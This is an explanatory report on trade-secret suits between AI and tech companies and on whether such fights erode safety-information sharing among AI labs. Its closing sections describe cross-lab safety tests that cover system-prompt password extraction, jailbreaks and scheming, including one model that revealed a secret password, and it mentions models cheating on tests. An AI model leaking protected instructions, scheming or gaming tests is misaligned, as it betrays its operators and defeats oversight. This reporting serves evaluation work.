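Apple's spokesperson said in late November that OpenAI "has already been ordered to stop using Apple's confidential information". But reports of the hearing describe a voluntary promise, and Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026) still listed the injunction as something Apple had requested. Davila may have written the promise into an order by consent, as judges often do. Apple's statement would then be literally true, and OpenAI would be in contempt of court if it broke the promise, but the order would not mean Davila had found that OpenAI took or used Apple's confidential information.

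The orders clearly in force are therefore the ones about evidence. OpenAI is bound at least by its own undertaking on the use of Apple's secrets. The trial is due to start on 19 July 2027.

### OpenAI's countersuit

OpenAI filed counterclaims on 27 November, accusing Apple of setting "a trap that can be sprung" whenever Apple wanted to slow down a competitor. According to Shultz (2026), in *Apple and OpenAI Accuse Each Other of Stealing Trade Secrets*, OpenAI says Apple encourages staff to store work files in their personal iCloud accounts and to discuss work over their personal iMessage accounts. OpenAI says this mixes their private and work files so much that they can hardly leave without taking something of Apple's. It also alleges that Apple blocks an orderly separation of the accounts and keeps accessing them after people leave. OpenAI had made a similar argument earlier, calling the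 problem one "of Apple's own making", as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI tells the court Apple’s trade-secret case is “a mess of Apple’s own making”*.

If OpenAI is right about Apple's practices, they would innocently explain why former employees still have many of their old files. They might also weaken Apple's claim that it took reasonable measures to keep its information secret. They would not explain a new visit to Apple's servers, a request for parts at an interview or the work of the metal finisher. Apple replied that its case was about deliberate theft, "not about inadvertent retention of Apple information". Shultz finds OpenAI's general point about Apple believable but is not persuaded by its defence of Tan and Liu.

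Apple has sued over departures before. JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026) reports that Apple sued the chip start-up Rivos in 2022 and settled in 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 Apple sued a former Vision Pro engineer who had joined Snap. These cases are weak support for the idea of a trap, because a company might sue like this either to frighten departing employees or because a few of them really had stolen from it.

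OpenAI also accuses Apple of theft. It says that a man left Apple, worked at OpenAI for six months and returned to Apple with OpenAI's documents. In October it said he had taken more than 100 files and had sent some of them to personal accounts just after midnight in Singapore on his final day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Ex-Employee Sent Files Before Rejoining Apple* (2026). The files allegedly included images of an unreleased device, manufacturing data and details of suppliers. Apple replied that it could not find any OpenAI information and that OpenAI had filed the accusation without warning.

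OpenAI is now in much the same position as xAI was, since it infers from the timing that the man may have joined to steal. By Lin's reasoning, Apple would not be liable merely because someone it hired had OpenAI's files. But *OpenAI fires back at Apple with trade secrets countersuit* (Hines, 2026) reports that OpenAI also alleges the man presented its plans to senior Apple staff, apparently at Apple's request. If that happened, Apple did more than hire someone who had taken files, which is what OpenAI would have to show under Lin's reasoning.

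The two companies are also fighting over suppliers. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Countersues Apple For Stealing Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that Apple says OpenAI misled one supplier, while OpenAI accuses Apple of discouraging suppliers from working on OpenAI's future devices. Apple can lawfully remind suppliers of their contracts, so OpenAI's accusation depends largely on what Apple told them.

The hostility between Apple and OpenAI has commercial causes as well as staff moves. Apple put ChatGPT into its products under a 2024 agreement, but OpenAI thought Apple had not promoted it enough and was considering legal action before Apple sued, according to *Apple sues OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft* (Tilo, 2026). Apple has since turned to Google's Gemini, and OpenAI's devices would compete with Apple's main business.

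### What xAI's complaint lacked

*Waymo v. Uber* was the model for such cases before the AI labs began suing. It centred on files downloaded by Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who left Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, in 2016 to found a start-up that Uber soon bought. The trial began in February 2018. Uber settled within the week for 0.34% of its shares, worth about $245 million, and agreed to keep Waymo's confidential information out of its cars. Prosecutors later charged Levandowski, who pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft and received an 18-month sentence. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

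The table compares what each plaintiff alleged.

| | Apple v. OpenAI | xAI v. OpenAI | Waymo v. Uber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Device design and manufacture | AI source code and data centres | Sensors for self-driving cars |
| Conduct by the hiring company's own people | Its hardware chief asked candidates for parts and for news of secret projects | A recruiter exchanged messages with two engineers, but xAI had no message asking for secrets | Executives met the engineer while he still worked at Google |
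| When the main files left | After Liu had started at OpenAI | Before either engineer could start there | Before the engineer resigned |
| Equipment kept | A work laptop | None in the claims that mattered most; the engineers allegedly copied code to personal storage | None central to the case; he had copied the files |
| Sign of use | A supplier carried out Apple's process for OpenAI | None that Lin accepted | A supplier accidentally sent Waymo a drawing of an Uber circuit board that resembled its own |
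| Outcome so far | Undertaking and discovery orders; trial in July 2027 | Dismissed; on appeal | Settled during trial |

Tan's alleged role is the most important difference between the two cases, because xAI had no comparable evidence against OpenAI's managers. If Tan, OpenAI's hardware chief, asked candidates to bring secret parts to an interview, Apple can argue that OpenAI itself acquired the secrets improperly, since a company acts through its managers. Improper acquisition is enough under the DTSA, so Apple would not need to prove that OpenAI later built anything with the secrets.

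The date of Liu's alleged downloads from Apple's storage also matters because, unlike the two engineers whom xAI accused of copying code, he was already developing hardware at OpenAI by then. Apple still has to show that he downloaded the files for his job at OpenAI.

The retained laptop helps Apple in a more practical way, because a company's own equipment can hold messages and access records that let it describe what happened in detail.

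Evidence is not the only difference between the cases. They have different judges, Davila and Lin, and Davila had not ruled on OpenAI's motion to dismiss when he made his "highly likely" remark. He might still throw out part of the case.

### Proving use inside a trained model

Apple's allegations that OpenAI used its secrets concern physical objects and outside companies. When OpenAI's device goes on sale, Apple can buy one, take it apart and examine the finish under a microscope. It can also ask the metal finisher which customer ordered the work. In Waymo's case, too, a supplier revealed the alleged use. An AI lab trains its models in its own data centre, where usually no outsider can see whether it is using a rival's secrets.

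A trained model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which software adjusts gradually as it processes text and other data. At every stage, the lab makes choices that affect the result, such as how much code to include in the data, how quickly to adjust the weights and when to move from easy problems to hard ones. The weights contain no record of those choices. Repeating the same training method can produce different weights, and a lab can reach similar ability with another method. So an expert with every weight in a rival's model could seldom tell whether its engineers had borrowed a particular training method.

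Copying the weights would be easier to detect, because a model built on stolen weights usually still resembles the original after some further training. Stolen data may also be detectable if the model reproduces passages that existed only in the owner's private collection, and some owners plant unique strings of text so that they can detect copying. But researchers who change labs mostly take methods they remember, which don't leave this kind of evidence in a model.

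Proof would therefore have to come mainly from the records of how the lab built its model.

Software teams log who changed each line of code and when, and AI researchers usually log the settings of their experiments. A lab normally finds a good setting by trying many values on small models. If a rival's unusual setting appeared in a large training run soon after an engineer arrived from that rival, with no earlier trials, it would look as if someone had brought the setting along. A long record of trials would be the new employer's best defence. Logs would not settle every case, since an experienced engineer might guess a good value, and logs show who entered a number but not how that person got it.

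Experts can compare the two labs' code for shared mistakes, odd names, leftover comments and sections that serve no purpose, which two teams are unlikely to produce independently. They have to exclude the free software that nearly every lab builds on. This method works best when someone copied carelessly. An engineer can now have an AI system rewrite a program in another language, which removes most of these details but may leave the same underlying design.

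A judge can let outside experts see both companies' secrets without letting either company see the other's. The experts could interview the people who built the model and check whether documents support their account of where an idea came from. They could also train small models with and without the disputed method to estimate what it was worth, which would help the court set damages. Small models don't always behave like large ones, but repeating a full training run would usually cost far too much. Neutral experts may also be hard to find, because many people who understand this work have worked for one of the labs.

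These methods are weakest for negative trade secrets. If an engineer tells a new team to skip a method that failed elsewhere, the only trace is that the team never tried it. A reviewer might notice the omission if the method was an obvious one to try, but the team could say that it was short of time or had read a discouraging paper.

Someone may also delete these records before a judge allows discovery, so Davila's concern about preserving evidence matters beyond the hardware industry. The risk of deletion also helps explain why the alleged conduct of interviewers is so valuable to a plaintiff. A lab that can prove its rival improperly obtained a secret in a meeting does not have to find that secret in the rival's weights to establish liability.

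### How common these suits have become

Suits over departing staff have spread beyond the largest AI companies. In September 2025 Scale AI sued Mercor, a rival supplier of training data, and a former employee who had moved there, alleging that he took more than 100 confidential documents. The following month Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, sued two former engineers who had joined the AI start-up Percepta. Defendants in such cases often dispute the allegations, and a filing alone does not prove them.

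Such cases are hard to count. US federal courts record which suits rely on the DTSA but not which involve AI, and people may disagree about whether to class a dispute as an AI case or as a sales or hardware case. The increase may partly reflect the industry's growth, since more people now change jobs with valuable information.

Few moves between rivals lead to lawsuits. Apple sued two of the more than 400 former employees it says work at OpenAI, and OpenAI did not sue when Meta hired ten of its researchers in one summer. There are more disputes than lawsuits, though, because companies also settle accusations through lawyers' letters and private arbitration, which seldom become public.

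## How could a fight over staff stop rivals from sharing information?

A lab that suspects a rival of stealing its training methods may still discover something the rival should know about, such as a jailbreak that works on both companies' models. Sharing under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement is voluntary, so the lab can send a full warning at once, send a vague one late, or say nothing.

A fight over staff could make a lab less likely to share information with a rival in at least four ways. The lab may expect less in return, or its lawyers may worry about what a message could reveal. It may have adopted secrecy rules that also block warnings, and its researchers may have stopped talking to friends at the other company. Some of these can happen without any ill will.

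### Doubts about getting anything back

When a lab tells competitors about its weak points, much of the benefit to the lab is the prospect that they will warn it in the future. A talent raid may make those warnings seem less likely.

Aggressive recruiting is weak evidence that a company would mishandle confidential safety information. Meta broke no known promise to OpenAI when it hired ten OpenAI researchers, and a company can recruit aggressively and still keep its word about security. But a lab can't see how a rival handles confidential warnings, so it will probably judge the rival by the conduct it can see. It may suspect that a competitor paying nine-figure sums to get ahead might also be tempted to use a safety report to improve its own products, or to withhold a warning that would help the lab.

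A raid may also remove the people who kept the exchange going. If an engineer who always answered promptly leaves, neither company knows whether the replacement will answer as promptly.

Whether executives' insults matter depends on who decides what to share. Security engineers might pass on a routine warning without asking an executive. Sensitive information is more likely to need approval from someone senior, who may be angry at the rival lab.

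Suspicion can also be self-fulfilling. If one lab expects less information from a rival and so sends less, the rival receives fewer warnings and concludes that the lab is holding back. Both may stop sharing even though neither meant to cheat.

### Technical exchanges as evidence

Apple's suit has already given Apple's lawyers access to some of OpenAI's records. A researcher who writes to someone at a company suing their employer has to assume that lawyers on both sides may read the message.

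Receiving a warning can be risky as well as sending one. Suppose Lab A tells Lab B how attackers tricked its model and mentions an unpublished training step. Six months later, Lab B's engineers independently come up with a similar step. Lab A now has a dated email showing that Lab B knew about its version, and Lab B has to prove that its engineers didn't use it. Lab B's lawyers might prefer that the engineers never open such reports. The Forum's agreement limits the use of shared material to safety and security, but that may not reassure the lawyers, because the dispute would be over whether Lab B had respected that limit.

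A lab that is suing a rival over its training methods has to show that it guarded them, so it will not want to describe related methods to that rival, even under a confidentiality agreement. A frank account of a security failure could also help opposing lawyers portray the lab as careless.

Lawyers will therefore want to read messages before they go out. That takes time, and a warning about an attack in progress is most useful in the first few hours. The lawyers also have more reason to delay than to hurry, because people will blame them if they approve a message that later damages the company in court, but probably nobody will trace it back to them if a rival suffers an attack that an earlier warning would have prevented.

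### Secrecy rules that block safety findings

A lab that has lost staff may limit who can read its research, divide projects so that few people see the whole, and require approval before anyone discusses work with outsiders. It adopts these rules to stop people from taking its methods to a competitor, but the rules can also block the sharing of safety findings, because the same documents often contain both. A researcher may have to describe how the lab rewarded a model during training to explain why it learned to cheat on its tests, and an engineer may have to describe a filter to explain how an attacker got past it. Someone has to remove the secret details before the lab can share the finding, and a busy manager may find it easier to refuse permission.

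A lab that adopts these rules because one rival raided it will share less with every other lab, not just that rival. The rules may also outlast the quarrel, since someone has to take responsibility for relaxing them.

Companies sometimes disclose more when their staff can leave more easily. Kang and Lee's *How Innovating Firms Manage Knowledge Leakage* studied a 1998 ruling in which a California appeals court refused to enforce non-compete clauses from other states. The ruling suddenly increased the risk that companies outside California would lose people to competitors there. Those companies responded by filing more patents, which disclose the inventions they cover.

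Armstrong, Glaeser and colleagues studied a ruling that strengthened employers' rights over what their staff invented. The inventors it affected became less likely to leave, and they disclosed their innovations sooner than unaffected colleagues at the same company. This suggests that a company may be more willing to disclose innovations when it feels secure in its ownership of them.

AI labs patent little, so they are less able to respond in either way. A lab also can't use a patent to profit from discovering that its model gives dangerous answers. AI labs are therefore more likely to respond to departures with secrecy than companies that rely on patents are.

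### Researchers who stop talking to former colleagues

A lot of technical knowledge passes between former colleagues. Corredoira and Rosenkopf (2010), in *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot*, quote a semiconductor executive as saying that everybody in Silicon Valley knew everybody "because at one time or another everyone worked together". They also cite an engineer whose employer left no time for a life outside work, but whose colleagues still called friends at other companies before starting a project.

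Researchers at rival labs could share safety news by calling each other. One who notices a model behaving oddly might ask a former colleague whether they have seen the same thing, weeks before either knows enough to write a formal report.

After a raid, a call to someone at a rival lab may look like a job inquiry, and a lawsuit makes the call riskier. xAI and Apple both based accusations on private messages. Researchers who followed those cases could easily decide to stop writing to friends at other labs.

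Informal calls between rival labs can stop without any executive ordering it, and a company may not notice because nobody counts them. Members of a formal information-sharing arrangement could keep meeting on schedule after the conversations that gave them their best leads had stopped.

### A worked example

A simple repeated game shows how trust and cost interact. The numbers are invented and do not estimate anything about real labs.

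In every round, two labs each decide whether to send the other a warning. Sending one lowers a lab's payoff by c, which covers legal risk and lost advantage, and receiving one raises it by b. A gain in the next round is worth d times as much as the same gain now, where d is between 0 and 1, because the exchange may end or the lab cares more about the present.

The lab doesn't know whether its rival reciprocates or never shares. It assigns probability p to a rival that reciprocates, which starts by sharing and stops for good if the lab fails to share.

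- **The rival reciprocates.** If the lab always shares, it gains b − c in every round. Added up over all future rounds, with later ones discounted, this is worth (b − c)/(1 − d). If the lab withholds, it receives one warning worth b and then nothing. Sharing is therefore better by (b − c)/(1 − d) − b.
- **The rival never shares.** The lab sends one warning, loses c, sees that nothing comes back and stops. If it had withheld, it would have lost nothing.

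The lab weighs the two cases by how likely it thinks they are. Sharing pays if

p[(b − c)/(1 − d) − b] ≥ (1 − p)c.

The left side is the expected gain from a lasting exchange. The right side is the expected loss from a wasted warning.

Let b = 3 and d = 0.6. If a warning costs 1, the lab gains 2 in each round of a lasting exchange, for a total of 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5. Withholding would bring in 3, so sharing is better by 2. The condition becomes 2p ≥ 1 − p, so the lab should share if p is at least 1/3. The table repeats this calculation for higher costs.

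| Cost of a warning (c) | Lasting exchange with a rival that reciprocates | Taking one warning and giving none | Advantage of sharing | Trust needed (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | At least 1/3 |
| 1.5 | 3.75 | 3 | 0.75 | At least 2/3 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3 | −0.5 | No level is enough |

At a cost of 1.5, the lab needs twice as much trust, because it gains less from a good partner and loses more to a bad one. At a cost of 2, it would do better to withhold even if it were certain the rival would reciprocate. With these numbers, sharing becomes impossible above a cost of 1.8.

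Suppose that before a fight p is 0.5 and c is 1, so the lab shares. A raid that lowers p to 0.3 ends the exchange, even if c, the downside of sharing a warning, stays the same. A lawsuit that leaves p at 0.5 but raises c to 1.5 also ends it. But if p had started at 0.9 and fallen to 0.7, the lab would still share, even with c at 1.5. Equally bitter fights can therefore end sharing between some labs and not others, depending on how much they trusted each other beforehand. Executives who make peace in public may restore some trust, but they do little to lower c while a lawsuit continues.

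A lab that expects the arrangement to collapse soon also has less reason to behave well in the meantime. If d falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and sending a warning still lowers a lab's payoff by 1, the trust needed rises from 1/3 to 3/4.

Unlike the labs in the game, real labs can send some warnings and withhold others. In a fight, they would probably first hold back the most revealing reports, or remove the useful detail from them, while still sending routine notices. The Forum also has six members, and a lab that cheats one of them may lose the goodwill of the rest, so cheating is riskier than it is between two players.

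The game also makes it too easy to spot a rival that never shares. In reality, a rival that sends nothing for three months may be withholding information, or it may have found nothing worth reporting. A lab has to guess which, and it is more likely to suspect withholding if the rival has just hired away half of one of the lab's research teams.

### Warnings that protect the sender

In the game, a warning only hurts the lab that sends it, but in practice some warnings also protect that lab. If the same criminals are attacking several labs, a lab that helps its rivals block them may face fewer attacks itself. A warning might also help keep a rival's model from contributing to a disaster, which could turn the public and regulators against the whole industry.

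In the game, this benefit reduces c. A benefit of 0.5 to the sender would cancel the increase from 1 to 1.5 that the lawsuit caused. If the benefit is at least as large as the cost, the lab should share even if it is sure the rival will never return the favour. Von Hippel (1988), in *Cooperation Between Rivals*, suggests that information about safety hazards can be of this kind, and gives the example of chemical companies telling each other about the dangers of dioxin.

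This objection is strong for threats that labs share, but weaker for flaws that affect only one company's model. A lab that finds a serious fault in a rival's product might gain customers by keeping quiet, and a lab that finds one in its own can usually fix it without telling anyone. Even when labs face the same threat, a lab may get most of the protection by going to the police or a government agency instead of the rival.

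People who change jobs may also help labs share information. Someone who has worked at both companies knows whom to call and can explain what each company means by its test results. They may also bring safety skills, which they can lawfully use in a new job. Leike, for example, brought his experience of trying to control very capable AI when he left OpenAI for Anthropic.

A raid could spread knowledge about safety even while it sours relations between executives. *Innovation through Inventor Mobility* (Reinmuth and Rockall, 2023) provides some support for this. Reinmuth and Rockall compared American states as the rules on non-compete clauses changed, and found that stricter enforcement reduced innovation, especially of the most novel kind. They think this was probably because less knowledge passed between companies.

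But recruits bring only what they knew when they left. They can teach a new employer how to test a model for dangerous abilities, but they can't tell it what their former lab has discovered since. Staff moves are therefore a poor substitute for labs warning each other about new attacks.

### Steel companies that traded know-how

Studies of other industries offer some evidence on how far these arguments hold. Von Hippel studied American minimills, which make steel by melting scrap in electric furnaces. He and his interviewers spoke, mostly by telephone, to managers at 11 companies. He chose the four largest in the industry, six others at random, and Quanex, which he added because people at the other companies told him it behaved differently.

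All the companies except Quanex regularly traded technical know-how that they considered their own, sometimes with direct competitors. Some trained a competitor's workers for free or sent staff to help it set up unfamiliar equipment. They kept no accounts, but expected something in return. Bayou Steel's interviewee said that the exchange "must be reciprocal", and Chaparral's said the company would not let people into its plant if they kept Chaparral out of theirs. The reciprocating rival in the game behaves in a similar way.

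Von Hippel explains the trading with a game. Let R be what a piece of know-how earns a company when its rival has it too, and let ΔR be the extra profit from having it alone. If two companies each start with one piece and trade, each ends up with two pieces worth 2R together. If neither shares, each keeps one piece worth R + ΔR. Trading is better for both if R is greater than ΔR, meaning that having the know-how alone adds less than it earns when shared.

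Aerospace engineers told him and his students that they normally exchanged most know-how freely, but stopped sharing anything relevant when a competition for an important government contract was approaching. They started again once the government had awarded the contract. Secrecy had become more valuable for a while, which was enough to stop the sharing even without a falling-out.

The same could happen at AI labs before a major model release. If two labs exchanged fewer warnings in the months after a raid, the cause might be the raid or a race to launch new products. Meta's recruiting in 2025 was part of an attempt to catch up, so the two explanations would be hard to separate.

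The study also shows why managers worry about informal contact. For several years, one minimill was the only one that could roll a particular steel shape, which earned it an extra $140 a ton. Then its production staff explained the technique to a competitor at a trade meeting, which infuriated the sales department.

Von Hippel argues that informal trading works best when each piece of know-how is too small to justify a contract and is protected only by its secrecy. The recipient can then use it without fearing legal action from the company that supplied it. A lawsuit between two AI labs would weaken that confidence.

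His evidence is limited because the managers were describing their own conduct, which he could not check, and he did not ask whether trading stopped after one company hired another's staff. Most of the know-how was also modest, such as a better furnace roof that saves some money, whereas a training method could decide which AI lab leads the industry. *Conversations among Competitors* (Stein, 2008) suggests why this difference matters. In its theoretical model, competitors exchange ideas honestly because each needs the other's latest idea to produce the next one, and more valuable ideas tend to stay within small groups. If AI labs behave similarly, the most sensitive warnings would pass between two or three companies that trust each other, and a single quarrel could badly disrupt that exchange.

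### Lawsuits and departing chip engineers

Semiconductor companies have long used lawsuits to discourage employees from leaving. In the 1980s, Intel's chief executive reportedly told the company's top lawyer to file two intellectual-property suits every quarter to deter engineers from leaving with its technology. *Reputations for Toughness in Patent Enforcement* (Agarwal, Ganco and Ziedonis, 2009) tested whether suing had an effect, using data on 447 American semiconductor companies from 1973 to 2003. The data included 270 patent suits and 1,166 moves by inventors between companies.

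The study used patent citations to measure how much knowledge the inventors carried. A patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on, so a company that learns from a new recruit will usually cite the recruit's former employer more often. The study tested whether this increase was smaller when the former employer had sued many people in the previous five years.

Each additional suit reduced the citations that would otherwise have followed a hire by about 5% if the new employer was well established, and by about 10% if it was young, small or privately owned. The effect was similar in size in California, even though engineers there were known for talking freely across companies.

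Companies that had not been sued also built less on a litigious company's technology, which suggests that a suit between two AI labs could make a third more careful. The reduction was larger between companies that had faced each other in court.

But lawsuits did not come close to stopping the flow of knowledge. In the estimates for established companies, hiring one inventor was associated with about two-thirds more citations of the former employer's patents. At a 5% reduction per suit, the former employer would have needed to file roughly ten suits in five years to offset that increase.

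The study is also about technology that the suing company wanted to protect. If a rival copies less of it, the suit has achieved its purpose, and safety doesn't necessarily suffer. A lab that was confident it could protect its training methods might even become more willing to talk about security. For AI, the study supports only the narrower conclusion that people and companies become more careful about using knowledge from a former employer that often sues.

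Trade-secret suits might discourage sharing more than patent suits do, because a patent describes what its owner claims, while a researcher who is unsure which knowledge counts as a former employer's secret might say nothing at all. But their effect could also be weaker, because trade-secret theft is harder to prove than patent infringement, and xAI's two defeats against OpenAI may have made the threat less frightening.

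### Knowledge that returns to the former employer

Fewer studies have tested whether people who move connect their old and new employers. Corredoira and Rosenkopf used data on 154 semiconductor companies and 450 moves by inventors between 1980 and 1994. They asked whether a company that lost an inventor then cited the new employer's patents more often, after allowing for alliances, hiring in the other direction and how similar the two companies' technology was.

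When an inventor moved between two companies that were far apart, the former employer cited the new employer's patents about 25% more. The inventor's former colleagues may have stayed in touch, or they may just have started paying attention to the new employer. Patents are public, so the citations do not prove that anyone passed on private information.

Losing an inventor made no significant difference when the two companies were in the same metropolitan area or, outside the United States, in the same country. Corredoira and Rosenkopf think that neighbouring companies already had many other ways to learn from each other. But the contrast between near and distant companies was weaker in some of their checks, which followed the same pairs of companies over time.

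This result is less encouraging for AI labs than the headline figure of 25%. Many of their researchers work in or near San Francisco, so one more person moving across town may add little. A move between California and London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, might add more. Moves might also become more valuable if lawsuits cut off the other ways labs share information, but only if the people who moved still felt free to talk.

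The study also did not separate raids from ordinary departures. A researcher who leaves alone and on good terms is likely to keep friends at the old lab, but if ten leave in one summer and their old chief executive then talks of mercenaries, fewer of their former colleagues may return their calls. Earlier research on Dutch accounting firms, which Corredoira and Rosenkopf cite, found that losing staff threatened a firm's survival more when people left in groups for nearby competitors.

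### Rulings that keep people in their jobs

If raids damage cooperation, making it harder for employees to leave might protect it. State courts have ruled both ways on inevitable disclosure, which makes it possible to test this. *Trade secrets and innovation* (Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay, 2018) used these rulings to study 353,889 inventors between 1976 and 2003. It compared how inventors' work changed after their state adopted the doctrine with how the work of inventors elsewhere changed over the same years.

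Adoption reduced innovation by about 4% to 6% per inventor, measured by patents weighted by how often later patents cited them. Part of the drop may reflect companies keeping inventions secret instead of patenting them. The researchers found no support for the idea that inventors produced less because people and ideas no longer mixed. Their results fitted better with inventors having less reason to impress other employers when they could not easily change jobs.

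This weakens the argument that staff moves are valuable because they spread knowledge, though Reinmuth and Rockall concluded the opposite from their study of non-competes. The two studies agree that restricting moves reduces innovation but disagree about why. The reason matters for safety because, if moves mainly motivate people to work harder, restricting them would do little to stop safety knowledge from spreading.

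There is also evidence that restrictions can help companies cooperate. Hasan, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Protection and Strategic Alliances*, found that companies formed more alliances after courts in their home state adopted inevitable disclosure, and fewer after courts abandoned it. The effect was stronger for companies that depended heavily on specialised knowledge. A company may be more willing to show a partner some of its work if the partner can't easily hire the employees who know the rest.

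California's AI labs have no such protection, so by this reasoning they might be cautious about working closely together even if they had never fought over staff. But alliances usually rest on a negotiated contract that benefits both sides, while one lab can warn another about a jailbreak without a contract. The rulings also applied to every company in a state and did not require one partner to accuse the other of theft, as a trade-secret suit does.

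## Have these fights reduced information-sharing among AI labs?

The labs have kept sharing safety information since the fights over staff began, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have started to cooperate in new ways. The available evidence does not show that a raid or a lawsuit ended any exchange between two labs. This finding is weak, though, because most warnings are confidential, and a lab could have halved the number of warnings it sent a rival after the summer of 2025 without anyone outside the two companies noticing.

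### What the Forum's members have shared

The information-sharing agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's members signed in March 2025 grew out of more cautious exchanges. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum spent the previous year working with the companies' experts and lawyers on what competitors could safely tell each other, and tried out briefings on material that members were publishing anyway. It helped alert researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several ways of jailbreaking models and when OpenAI issued reports on threats it had found.

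The agreement limits how a recipient may use a warning. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses, including detecting attacks, testing models, strengthening safeguards and planning for incidents. One of the nine comes close to ordinary product development, because it lets a member use shared material to guide "safety-specific" work on its models, such as generating artificial training data to fix a known weakness. A rival would struggle to tell whether that data had also made the model better at something customers pay for. A lab that distrusts another after a raid will probably worry most about this use.

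The Forum says it has also built legal and technical systems to keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It has not explained what happens to a member that breaks the rules. A commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* noted that the full agreement is not public, so they could not find out how anyone would enforce it, "if at all".

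The main published account of the agreement in use is the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, from February 2026. The Forum reported that members had successfully shared all the kinds of information covered, including security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It had also used the agreement to write guidance and build test data for "dual-use" prompts, which might come from either a legitimate scientist or someone planning an attack. In May the Forum added that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

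Neither update gives the number of warnings, the companies that sent them or an example of an attack that a warning prevented. The Forum also depends on its members' support, which gives it a reason to describe the first year favourably. Its updates are good evidence that the exchange exists, but they don't show whether all six members share freely or one sends almost nothing.

They also provide very little to compare the later period with. Meta began recruiting OpenAI's researchers three months after the two companies signed the agreement, while the Forum was still designing the procedures for sharing. Most of the sharing the Forum reported in February 2026 therefore probably happened after the raid. If OpenAI and Meta shared less than they otherwise would have, the drop wouldn't show, because there was no earlier period of more open sharing under the agreement.

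### Whether Meta stayed and xAI joined

Meta was still a member of the Forum almost a year after the raid. On 4 June 2026, the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that all six member firms, including Meta and OpenAI, were parties to the agreement (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

This rules out an open break between the two companies up to that date. It is weaker evidence of how they treated each other, because membership is probably one of the last things a quarrel would change. A company that resigned from an industry safety body would attract bad publicity, but it could stay and quietly withhold whatever it liked.

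xAI was not on the Forum's list of members in May 2026 or on Meserole's in June, and the 2025 agreement covered only members. The Forum announced in February that it wanted to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other developers of leading models. By May it was still working on this. xAI would be an obvious candidate, but neither update names it, or says whether it had ever asked to join.

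xAI was therefore outside the arrangement before it sued OpenAI. The lawsuit can't have driven it out, though it may have made it harder to bring in. Any new member would have to accept that its warnings might reach OpenAI, and a company that has accused OpenAI of stealing its source code may not want to describe its weak points to OpenAI's engineers.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

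In the same summer as Meta's raid, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, the best-documented cooperation since the fights began. Both published their results on 27 August 2025. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models. Each company switched off some outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

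OpenAI looked at four kinds of behaviour:

- **Following the right instructions.** A company that builds a product on a model gives it standing instructions, which users should not be able to override. The Claude models did very well. In one test, a user tried to trick the model into revealing a password hidden in those instructions, and both Claude models and OpenAI's o3 kept it secret every time.
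- **Resisting jailbreaks.** The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI's reasoning models. In one scenario, part of the apparent gap with o3 came from mistakes by the automatic grader.
- **Admitting ignorance.** In tests for made-up facts, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. o3 and o4-mini declined far fewer but gave more false answers.
- **Scheming,** in which a model deceives people or works against them in pursuit of a goal. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall. Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned before answering than when it did not.

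Anthropic tested, among other things, whether OpenAI's models would help someone misuse them and whether they flattered users. OpenAI said that o3 performed well and that Anthropic found several weaknesses OpenAI was already trying to fix. It also said that some of Anthropic's more unusual scenarios, such as those about whistleblowing, were useful because its own researchers had not focused on them.

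Both companies accepted some embarrassment. Anthropic, for example, let OpenAI publish a case in which Opus 4 identified a user's attempt to trick it but still gave away the password. But the exercise required less trust than a confidential warning does. The models tested were already on sale, and GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released, was excluded. OpenAI ran its tests through Anthropic's public interface for developers, and neither company had to describe how it trained its models.

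The comparison is also a limited measure of the models, because OpenAI knew its own systems much better than Anthropic's. OpenAI warned readers against drawing sweeping conclusions. The results matter less to the question of trust than the two companies' agreement to run the exercise during a summer when recruiters were calling their staff with very large offers.

### The withdrawal of Claude

Anthropic cut off another part of OpenAI from Claude that same month. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic announced the decision on 1 August, after finding that OpenAI's engineers were using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, before GPT-5 launched. Anthropic called this a direct violation of its terms of service.

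Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing products. The Decoder, citing *Wired*, reports that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared it with its own models. The comparisons covered programming, creative writing and responses to requests involving self-harm, defamation and child sexual abuse material.

OpenAI answered that testing other companies' models to measure progress and improve safety was standard in the industry. Its chief communications officer, Hannah Wong, said the company respected Anthropic's decision but found it "disappointing considering our API remains available to them", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*. An API is the interface developers use to connect their software to a model.

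OpenAI and Anthropic had finished their joint safety tests before Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access, and they still published the results almost four weeks after the cut-off. The timing is therefore weak evidence that the companies had fallen out or that safety work had suffered. Anthropic also promised that OpenAI would keep access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that the cut-off and the joint tests were unrelated (Zeff, 2025, *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*).

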